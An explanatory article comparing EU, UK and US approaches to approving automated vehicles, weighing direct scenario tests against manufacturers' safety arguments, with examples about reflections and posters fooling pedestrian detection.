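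The European Union combines a safety argument with direct tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. The approval authority also audits the manufacturer's safety concept, which must cover problems such as false and missed detections.

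None of the regulation's minimum traffic scenarios includes a picture or a reflection, and a car could avoid every pedestrian while also braking for every poster. But manufacturers must also create scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, so an authority would have good grounds to ask how a car handles shop windows.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds requirements for automated valet parking. This is the first use for which the EU intends to lift its limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type. The car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in its path, including behind a curve and on a ramp, and continue once the object is gone. This test would reveal whether the system keeps detecting an object that has left, but not whether it mistakes a reflection for an object. The manufacturer specifies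 the smallest relevant object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The difficulty of the test therefore depends partly on what the system can detect, although the authority sets the criteria for passing.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety in Great Britain. Later rules will specify the evidence required, so the Act doesn't settle how much direct testing there will be. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

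US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. In March 2026, Sidley noted that no federal regulation covered automated driving systems, and expected the United States not to copy the UN text into its own rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes 14 final rules from June that remove obsolete text from existing standards. The federal standard for automatic emergency braking tests whether a car detects pedestrians, but it isn't an approval test for driverless cars. For those, NHTSA relies mainly on incident reports, investigations and recalls, and it has asked to renew its reporting requirement for three years. Some states, such as California, also require permits.

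### Tests or arguments

Direct tests give results that are easy to compare and hard to dispute, because a car either stops for the dummy or doesn't, whichever sensors it has. But a developer can tune a car to a published test, and a few successful runs provide little information about rare errors. The EU regulation suggests an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and its software would change many times in that period.

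A safety argument can draw on more evidence, including the physics of reflections, tests of each sensor and reports from the road, and can cover hazards specific to one design. But the manufacturer chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and an assessor may not think to ask about reflections in shop windows either. The US approach avoids delaying useful vehicles while officials study a long document, but other road users may be the first to encounter the faults.

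I think the EU's combination is the most convincing, as long as the authority doesn't test only published scenarios. The regulation lets the authority check any performance requirement with its own tests. It could choose shop windows, posters and empty roads on streets that the manufacturer hasn't seen, and compare the results with the error rates claimed in the safety argument. Fifty such scenes would be too few to prove a low error rate, but if the manufacturer claimed one error in 10,000 and the car made two in those 50, the claim would almost certainly be wrong.
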